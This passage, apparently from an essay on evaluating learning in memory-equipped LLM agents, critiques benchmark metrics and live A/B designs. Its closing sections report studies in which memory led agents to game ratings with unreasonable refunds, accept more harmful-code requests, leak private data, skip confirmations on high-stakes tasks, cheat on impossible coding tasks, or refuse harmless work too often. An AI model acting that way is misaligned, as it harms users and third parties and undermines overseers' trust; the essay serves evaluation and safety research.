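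One run with Opus 5 shows how EvoTest can stop an agent from improving. In a game about combining gems, the agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. One combination had failed, and by the fifth play the prompt banned many others that the agent hadn't tested.

The no-memory rows show the values these measures take when there is no learning to measure. Kimi K3's best score without memory is 23 points above its mean, because the best of several attempts is usually better than a typical one. A high best score is therefore poor evidence of learning. The same caution applies to the human results. Li, Qiu and colleagues had 21 to 30 students play each game, and the top scorers averaged a best score of 84.3, above every agent. But those players were picked for their high scores, and the average over all players was 43.6.

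Opus 5 without memory appears to get 5.1 points worse, although it carries nothing from one play to the next. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be luck alone. The drop is 6.3 points in the games that change between plays and 4.0 in the games that don't, so some of the later versions may be harder.

Subtracting the no-memory agent's change corrects for this drift, and here it changes the conclusion. On raw scores, Kimi K3 with its full history seems to improve about 50% more than Opus 5, by 16.9 points against 11.4. After subtraction, the two improve almost equally, by 16.6 and 16.5 points. The OpenCode results have no such control, but their improvements of more than 20 points are too large for drift of this size to explain.

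Averaging slopes over games of different lengths is also a problem, because a steady rise of 40 points gives a slope of 10 over five plays but only 4.4 over ten. The late-minus-early difference is about 30 in both cases, so it is safer for comparing agents across all 20 games.

The changing games also help separate remembering what worked from knowing why. In a further test, agents played ten times, either repeating the same version or getting a new one each time. Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.90 with the same version to 2.23 with new ones, while Opus 5's fell from 4.10 to 3.51. In the promotion game, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk go with which preferences, so it could often choose well immediately, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Li, Qiu and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison, and with three trials per game, only the larger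 drops look reliable.

### Peaks and low points of the running mean

*Is One Score Enough?* introduces a wider set of measures called SeqMem-Eval. Its designers tried eight versions of memory methods with two models, Qwen3-8B and MiniMax-M2.7, on six datasets, each in one fixed order. Some of their measures come from the running mean, AS(t):

peak-to-end drop = highest AS(t) − AS(T)

recovery = AS(T) − lowest AS(t)

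They read a large drop as a sign that the method got worse and a large recovery as a sign that it improved. They also record where in the stream the lowest point occurs.

In the ten-task example, the measures work for A and B but not for C.

| | No-memory control | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-to-end drop | 4 | 0 | 21 | 4 |
| Recovery | 6 | 19 | 0 | 6 |

The control has the same drop and recovery as C, and both come entirely from differences in task difficulty. Both measures also depend heavily on the first few results, because the running mean lags behind the agent's current ability. On pass-or-fail tasks, AS(1) is 0 or 100. If the agent passes task 1, the peak is 100, so the drop is 100 minus the final average. If it fails, the recovery is the final average.

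SeqMem-Eval's formulas start at task 1, but its published results must start later. On HumanEval, for example, Qwen with G-Memory finished at 83.3% with a drop of 11.4 points and a recovery of zero. Starting at task 1 would have given either a drop of 16.7 points or a recovery of 83.3. Every lowest point in the results comes at least a tenth of the way through a stream, so SeqMem-Eval presumably skipped the first tenth.

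That helps, but a tenth of the HumanEval stream is only 13 problems. The largest recovery in the study, 18.5 points, is for MiniMax with ExpRAG, a method that retrieves similar past tasks. The figures match an agent that passed 10 of the first 13 problems and 126 of all 132. It's hard to call that a recovery when the agent failed only six problems, three of them among the first 13.

With Qwen, all eight methods show drops of between 9 and 17 points on HumanEval, which the designers read as early success followed by degradation. But the published drops don't include one for the model without memory. If HumanEval's early problems are easier, the no-memory model would show a similar drop, and the memories may not have deteriorated at all.

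### New tasks for a frozen memory

Held-out tasks are tasks the agent never uses to build its memory. The evaluator saves a copy of the memory at several points in the stream and tests each copy on the same held-out tasks, so a rise in accuracy can't come from easier tasks. SeqMem-Eval reports the accuracy of the final memory and the slope of accuracy over the stream.

On APIBench, where the model writes code that calls a suitable software service, Qwen with G-Memory scored 80.8% on the stream, 16.3 points above its no-memory score of 64.5%. But on 120 held-out tasks, it scored 67.5% with the final memory and 67.8% without any.

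If memory changes the result on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error on 120 tasks is about 4 points. G-Memory may therefore have given a small benefit on new tasks, but a benefit of 16 points is unlikely. Similar requests may have been close together in the stream, making old answers unusually helpful there. The final memory may also have lost something useful it held earlier.

The pattern extends beyond one dataset. The table gives Qwen's average gains over its no-memory scores on the five datasets that all the methods were run on. It leaves out two simple methods that show the model its most recent tasks.

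| Method | What it keeps | Gain on the stream | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRAG | Past tasks, found by similarity | +2.7 | −2.5 |
| DC-RS | A cheatsheet, rewritten for each task | +2.1 | −1.6 |
| AWM | Procedures from successful attempts | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| G-Memory | A graph of attempts and insights | +5.5 | +1.5 |
| ExpeL-ST | Successful attempts and general rules | +4.2 | +1.9 |
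| ExpeL-MT | The same, with up to three attempts per task | +13.8 | +2.6 |

Every method gained on the stream, but on held-out tasks all the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The slopes don't suggest growth either, since only 19 of the 44 are positive. Memories built from mathematics problems also lowered scores on physics questions.

ExpeL-MT has by far the largest gain on the stream, mostly because of its extra attempts. When an answer is wrong, the model reflects on it and tries again, up to twice. ExpeL-ST is similar but allows one attempt, and its gain is less than a third as large. On the held-out tests, which allowed one attempt for both, the two methods scored about the same. So the retries helped with the task at hand but don't seem to have improved the memory much. A fair control for ExpeL-MT would let the no-memory model retry too.

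Memory also increased token use. ExpRAG and the two simplest methods used between 4.3 and 4.7 times as many tokens as the no-memory model, ExpeL-MT 7.4 times and G-Memory about 13 times. DC-RS used about 36 times as many and gained only 2.1 points.

Memory can also improve results on held-out tasks. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) let an agent running on gpt-5-mini build a memory from 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, then froze the memory and tested the agent on 50 new tasks of the same types. The agent solved 39 without memory and between 47 and 49 with it, depending on which entries the memory kept. With memory, it also needed about half as many steps.

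Reddy reports p < 0.001 for every version in a paired sign test, an exact form of McNemar's test. The totals rule this out for the version that solved 47 tasks, because even the most favourable split, eight tasks gained and none lost, gives p = 0.008. That would still be good evidence that the memory helps on new tasks, but not that its benefit grows, because Reddy tested only the finished memory.

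On the same household tasks, all four memory methods in the SeqMem-Eval study scored between 58% and 71%, below the 75% the model scored without memory. But that test had only 24 held-out tasks, so each one was worth 4.2 percentage points. The 75% also looks lucky, since the model without memory scored 53% on the stream. With so few tasks, the result is only weak evidence against Reddy's.

### One question, asked nine times

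PATH-Bench used repeated probes to compare helpful and harmful histories, but probes can also help to find out why a score changed.

*Is One Score Enough?* tracks one held-out engineering question, about how much steam condenses in an uninsulated pipe. Qwen with ExpeL-MT answered it at nine points during a stream of 873 engineering questions. ExpeL-MT keeps at most 20 general rules, and the researchers counted how many of them concerned heat and steam.

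| Tasks completed | 97 | 194 | 291 | 388 | 485 | 582 | 679 | 776 | 873 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about heat and steam | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The stream began with heat and thermodynamics and then moved on to electrical engineering, whose rules gradually replaced the earlier ones. After the last rule about heat disappeared, the model got the question wrong every time. The examples it retrieved were still relevant, so the researchers attribute the errors to the lost rules.

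This account of how a memory with limited space can lose something useful is plausible, but it rests on one question, which the researchers chose as an illustration, and the model's answers vary by chance. The wrong answer after 194 tasks came when the memory held more rules about heat than at any other point. Removing the heat rules from an early copy of the memory and asking the question many times would test the explanation directly.

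### Old tasks, tested again

The scores from all these tests fit into one table, with a row for each state of the memory and a column for each task. An ordinary run fills in only the scores from the first attempt at each task.

| Memory after | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tasks | First attempt | | | Baseline |
| 1 task | Re-test | First attempt | | Held-out test |
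| 2 tasks | Re-test | Re-test | First attempt | Held-out test |
| 3 tasks | Re-test | Re-test | Re-test | Held-out test |

As in the formula for anytime accuracy, a(k, i) is the score on task i after k tasks. The first attempt at task i is then S_i = a(i − 1, i). Backward transfer is the effect of later experience on earlier tasks. SeqMem-Eval measures it after h updates to the memory, averaging over all tasks that have had that many:

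backward transfer = average of [a(i − 1 + h, i) − S_i]

Forgetting compares the re-test with the best score so far on the same task:

forgetting = average of [best score on task i so far − a(i − 1 + h, i)]

If an agent fails a task, passes it on a re-test and fails it again later, its backward transfer on that task is 0 but its forgetting is 1.

With Qwen, backward transfer was often positive after a few updates, but it didn't keep growing as the agents gained experience. Even when a model repeated a task immediately after storing it, the improvement was often below 5 percentage points and sometimes negative. This is partly because some methods, including AWM and ExpeL-ST, store nothing from a failed attempt, so an agent that repeats the task has the same memory as before and can pass only by luck.

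Forgetting generally increased with the number of updates, which the designers interpret as interference from later memories. But the measure rises with more re-tests even when nothing is forgotten, because the best of several results can only go up. An agent that passes a task 70% of the time, whatever is in its memory, has an expected forgetting of 21 points after two tests and 29 after four. Real models pass some tasks every time and fail others every time, so the true bias is smaller. An evaluator could estimate it by testing the no-memory agent equally often and calculating its "forgetting" in the same way.

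*LifeMem* instead defines backward transfer as the percentage change from the score just after the agent learned each task. A fall from 10 to 5 counts as −50%, and a fall from 80 to 75 as only −6%. These figures can't be compared with SeqMem-Eval's. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) mentions the lack of standard reporting for forgetting and transfer as a problem across the field.

On either definition, backward transfer compares a memory only with its own earlier state, so it can be positive even when the agent would do better without memory. On data-analysis tasks with GPT-4o-mini, *LifeMem* reports backward transfer of +0.5% for ExpeL, but ExpeL scored 65.0 on those tasks and the agent without memory scored 73.5. Backward transfer therefore needs to be read alongside a no-memory control.

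Agents should also forget some things. If a customer moves house, an agent that still gives the old address has retained too much. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) uses a score that accounts for this, and finds that agents rely heavily on outdated memories in ways that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal. When re-testing, the evaluator should therefore use the currently correct answer and drop any task that no longer makes sense.

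AgentMemoryBench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, has five separate test modes, covering improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation to new tasks, and conflicts between old and new knowledge. An agent that keeps everything in memory might do well on retention and badly on conflicts, and a single average would hide the difference. The benchmark can also mix different kinds of tasks in one stream, as real work often does.

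The main obstacle to these measurements is the number of extra attempts they require. Each value of h in the backward-transfer formula requires almost another full pass through the stream. In the engineering stream, testing all 96 held-out questions after every one of the 873 tasks would take 83,808 extra attempts. Testing them at only nine checkpoints would take 864, which about doubles the number of attempts in the run.

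Copies of a text memory take up very little space, so an evaluator can save many during the stream and decide later which to test. An evaluator who can test only three should probably choose the empty memory, one from the middle of the stream and the final one. Testing only the empty and final memories would miss a benefit that grew for half the stream and then disappeared.

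## Measuring learning in live use

A company can't repeat a month of real work with its agent's memory switched off. Users bring each task once, usually with no answer key for scoring the result. Over time, they bring different tasks and get better at asking, and the company may replace the underlying model. Any of these changes can improve the agent's results even if it learns nothing.

### Rising curves without learning

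If a model upgrade after task 5 added 20 points to each of the no-memory control's later scores in the ten-task example, the control's running mean would rise from 46 after task 5 to 56 after task 10. The running mean of Agent A, which learns, rises from 50 to 59 over the same tasks without an upgrade.

A shift toward easier requests has the same effect. Suppose an agent without memory completes 80% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. If easy requests make up 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the total in four equally busy months, the monthly success rate rises from 60% to 72% and the running mean from 60% to 66%.

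Users also learn. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that in a study of 16 developers by the research group METR, one who had already spent more than 50 hours with the coding tool Cursor worked 38% faster. One developer is weak evidence, but if practice helps users write better requests, the agent's success rate will rise with their experience.

Some published curves have no protection against any of this. Applied Compute, which sells a memory system, tried the system on its own engineers' work with coding agents. *Memory in the wild* (Denton, Yu and Feng, 2026) reports that the share of memory look-ups that a language model judged critical to the task rose from under 10% to about 20% in two weeks. The memory may well have improved, since it was growing and engineers were flagging good and bad entries. But the engineers may also have brought more tasks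 that depended on company knowledge.

### Withholding memory from some users

The most direct remedy is to randomly assign some users or projects an agent without memory. Both groups then experience the same upgrades and changes in demand. User behavior can still bias the comparison, because people who find the agent without memory annoying may stop bringing it hard tasks, which raises the control's score and hides part of the gain. Evaluators should therefore compare the amount and kind of work each group brings, as well as how well it goes.

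*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simultaneous comparison of this sort at Keeta, a food-delivery company. Keeta split live traffic between GPT-5.4 and its intended replacement, a customer-service model that learns by retraining on its own mistakes. The figures below are the differences in customer satisfaction, in percentage points.

| Version of the new model | V0 | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 |
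|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction minus GPT-5.4's | −4.6 | −8.0 | −4.9 | −3.1 | +0.3 | +1.7 |

The gap closed by 6.3 points between the first version and the last. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 3.2 points for that change, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. Jiang, Lei and colleagues argue that fixes to the surrounding software don't affect the comparison, because both models received them. That is true only if the fixes helped both models equally. Many of the fixes came from inspecting the new model's failures, so they may have helped that model more.

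### Why single tasks are the wrong unit

A company has far more tasks than users, so switching memory on or off at random for each task gives a larger sample than doing so for each user. It can also understate the gain from memory, because tasks that share a memory affect one another. Suppose every task the agent records adds 0.1 points to the gain on later tasks. With memory always on, the gain after 100 tasks is 10 points. If a random half of the tasks neither read nor write memory, the agent has recorded only 50 of them, and the measured gain is 5 points.

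If memory-off tasks can still write notes, the memory fills at the normal rate, and the comparison gives a reasonable estimate of how much reading the current memory helps. It still doesn't compare a history with memory to a history without it. If memory helps the agent fix a bug, for example, the next memory-off task starts from the fixed code.

Comparing two memory designs this way is worse, because each can read the other's notes. tianpan.co's *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026) illustrates the mistake with a story about a four-point win that faded after launch. The story is only an illustration, but researchers who study recommendation systems have found the same problem in practice, which they call symbiosis bias. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) confirmed it with data from a large test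 on a global recommender. Keeping each group's data separate reduces the bias, but each algorithm then has less data to learn from.

The unit to randomise is therefore whatever shares a memory, such as a user, a project or a whole company. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) applies the same principle to requests that share caches and queues by assigning each isolated group of machines to one setting for a whole period.

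When results within a project are correlated, an average over many tasks is less precise than it would be if the tasks were independent. If each project has 50 tasks and any two results from the same project have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times what it would be for independent tasks. An average over 10,000 tasks is then about as precise as one over 1,700 independent tasks.

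Evaluators also need to check that the memory switch works. IBM's first test of memory in its CUGA assistant found no significant effect on 50 tasks. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) later reported that a fault had stopped the agent from writing anything to memory. After the repair, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash completed 93.2% of benchmark tasks with its full memory and 87.8% without memory, averaged over two runs per condition.

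A faulty comparison can also show a benefit that isn't real. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes an apparent 37-point gain from memory that arose because the code for extracting the agent's answers had been fixed only in the runs with memory. When the runs with and without memory used the same code, the gain was 1 point.

### Replaying old tasks

Another way to get a control is to save real tasks and rerun them later with memory off. This avoids giving users a worse agent and allows several attempts at each task. It works best when the outcome is easy to check and the evaluator can restore everything, including the files, to its original state.

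The choice of tasks can decide the result. For their replay test, Denton and colleagues picked about 25 pieces of past coding sessions by hand, most of them because memory was clearly needed. They built the memory from the same sessions, and the grading rewarded the agent for using it. Memory raised the scores in every category, which shows that the agent can find and use a note it needs but gives little evidence of how often ordinary work needs one.

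*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a replay for GitHub's coding assistant that kept the order of events. Agents built up a memory while working through older tasks, then used it to review later code changes. Memory raised precision (the share of reported problems that were real) by 3% and recall (the share of real problems reported) by 4%.

Replays are also biased when users take part, because the agent without memory may ask a question that the logged agent didn't, and the log then contains no answer. Simulated users can answer such questions. The Brazilian bank Nubank tests its agents on simulated customers, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that simulated and real scores were highly correlated across four deployed versions. Four versions are too few to show that a simulation would measure the effect of memory accurately.

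A replayed task also starts from files that the agent with memory helped to produce. The control therefore benefits from earlier gains, so the replay measures only what memory adds on that one task.

### Staggered start dates

If a company wants everyone to have memory eventually, it can switch memory on at different dates, chosen at random. Staggering the dates can also show whether the benefit grows with use. In the invented example below, a model upgrade adds 10 points to every project from month 3. Memory adds 2 points in its first month of use, 5 in its second and 8 in its third.

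| Projects | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from month 2 | 60 | 62 | 75 | 78 |
| Memory from month 3 | 60 | 60 | 72 | 75 |
| Memory from month 4 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 72 |
| No memory | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

The top row alone suggests a gain of 18 points. The month 4 column, however, shows gains of 8, 5 and 2 points for three months, two months and one month of memory, all with the same model and in the same season.

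The start dates have to be random because keen teams would otherwise start first. Even with random dates, early and late starters may differ partly for reasons other than the amount of experience. The old model wrote some of the early projects' notes, and users on those projects have had longer to get used to an agent that remembers.

Switching memory on and off repeatedly for the same users is riskier because notes and finished work from an "on" period carry over into the next "off" period. In simulations of such experiments, *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) finds that moderate carryover shrinks the estimated effect and that stronger carryover can produce a confident result in the wrong direction.

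### GitHub's test of memory in Copilot

GitHub's test of two agents with and without memory is the clearest published live comparison. Copilot's memories are short facts about a code repository, each with references to the lines that support it. Agents check those lines before relying on a memory.

| Agent | Outcome | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Pull requests (proposed code changes) merged | 90% | 83% |
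| Code review | Positive feedback on comments | 77% | 75% |

The coding agent's improvement is substantial, since the share of unmerged pull requests fell from 17% to 10%. GitHub gives p < 0.00001 for both results but doesn't disclose what it randomised, how many cases it had or how long the test ran. If the cases were independent, p-values that small would require at least about 900 pull requests and 18,000 rated comments in each group.

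They probably weren't independent, because all of Copilot's agents share one memory per repository. If the variance were 5.9 times as large, as in the earlier illustration, a result just under GitHub's threshold would have a p-value of about 0.07. GitHub's actual p-values may be far below the threshold. Another problem is that, if GitHub randomised single tasks, Copilot could have written a pull request without memory and then reviewed it with memory.

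I still consider the merge rates good evidence that memory helps, but they are averages, so they can't show whether the benefit grew. Growth may be limited anyway, since memories expire after 28 days, although agents can renew the useful ones by storing them again (GitHub, 2026, *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview*).

### What stands in for success

Without an answer key, companies rely on signs of success such as merged code. These signs can improve without the work getting better. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier finding that maintainers merged 83.8% of a set of pull requests written by Claude Code, but point out that high acceptance may not mean lasting quality, because problems can build up in a project over months.

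Acceptance rates also depend on how much the agent attempts. Cursor announced a code-completion model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). An agent that remembers its rejections might also become more cautious.

Keeta's offline tests include an extreme case. One training method produced a model that made errors in 1.88% of conversations, slightly less often than the version the company deployed, because it handed customers to human staff straight away. It completed 15.1% of the test cases, while the deployed version completed 94.1%.

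User ratings avoid some of these problems but can miss real benefits. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), the most detailed live experiment on memory, had 40 people talk to an AI diary companion over four months. It randomly assigned each of the 1,872 sessions to one of seven memory settings, from a summary of past conversations to the full history. Accuracy on direct questions about the past ranged from 19.7% to 70.1% across settings, but average satisfaction hardly differed. Every setting included the summary, so the experiment doesn't compare memory with no memory.

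Memory seldom came up, which makes the flat ratings less surprising. Sumida and colleagues found that users clearly referred to earlier conversations in only about 3.5% of sessions. In those sessions, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the companion responded properly to the reference than when it didn't. Even if memory caused all of that difference, it would raise average satisfaction across all sessions by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

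Corrections and repeat requests are ambiguous too. Users may stop correcting an agent because it has learned, or because they have given up on it. In the diary study, 62 of the 147 references to the past were users repeating something they had already told the companion. A fall in these repetitions would look like better memory even if users had stopped expecting the companion to remember.

Time and tokens per task are easy to record, but an agent can improve on both measures by skipping work it should do. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that after a user asked agents to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agents later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking first. Skipping those checks would reduce both time and tokens.

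### Harmful behavior as the score

The same measures can track harm if S_t is 1 when the agent breaks a rule on task t and 0 when it doesn't. A positive gain then means memory made the agent less safe. The running mean lags, so it is poorly suited to detecting a sudden rise in violations.

Sudden changes of this kind are possible. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

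In another of their experiments, a coding agent summarized strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references brought refusals back up to 66.9%. (The test had no control with unrelated text of the same length, so the longer prompt may explain part of the drop.)

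Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (*Remembering More, Risking More*, 2026) separated the effect of an agent's memory from changes in its tasks. They first ran an email agent on 1,867 real messages from an employee of Enron, an energy company nearing collapse. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated with and without memory, while the emails themselves became more sensitive.

They therefore saved the memory after every 200 messages and tested each copy on the same 40 harmless requests, without letting the agent record them. They counted a violation as memory-induced if the agent used something from memory to break a rule and didn't break one without memory. In simulated medical and university offices, the rate of these violations climbed to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that search widely through the past, but stayed at around 10% to 20% for one that favours recent messages.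 Shuffling the messages didn't remove the upward trend, so the memory's contents mattered more than their order.

These rates are too high to take literally. The main set contained only requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, and a language model judged the responses. When a person checked 855 pairs of responses, only half of the violations the judge had called memory-induced were real. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the whole curve without affecting its slope. I doubt this, because the judge wrongly flagged 17% of safe responses written with memory and only 5% of those written without. Its errors could well become more common as memory grows.

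The human labels still show a clear effect, with violations in 21% of the responses written with memory and 10% of those written without it. A test on coding agents checked automatically whether planted passwords and keys appeared in the agents' output, so it needed no judge. Exposure became more common as memory grew from zero to 20,000 tokens in all seven combinations of model and software, though with only 20 requests each.

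The content of an agent's memory matters as well as its length. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with memories of users' traits, such as impatience or thrift, in situations where those traits shouldn't affect the agent's actions. The memories distorted the tool settings the agents chose at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

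A falling violation rate doesn't always mean that an agent is improving, either. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that remembering past refusals makes agents safer but also less successful at harmless tasks, apparently because they refuse too often. Evaluators should plot the violation rate together with the success rate on harmless tasks.

### Testing after release

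A safety test before release covers the model with the memory it has at that point, which is often none. After release, each customer's agent accumulates a different memory, so agents that were identical at first can later behave differently. The customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation would have passed a test at round 50 and failed one at round 60.

Developers can test with large, realistic memories before release, but they can't anticipate every history. They can also regularly run a fixed set of probes on copies of memories from live use, with an empty memory as the control. They need permission to copy these memories, which may contain private data. A model upgrade calls for a new round of tests even if the memory hasn't changed, because the new model may use the old notes differently. In *The Memory Trap*, stronger Claude models cheated more with memory on a set of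 impossible coding tasks. Keeping dated copies of each memory lets developers see when a problem began and restore an earlier version.
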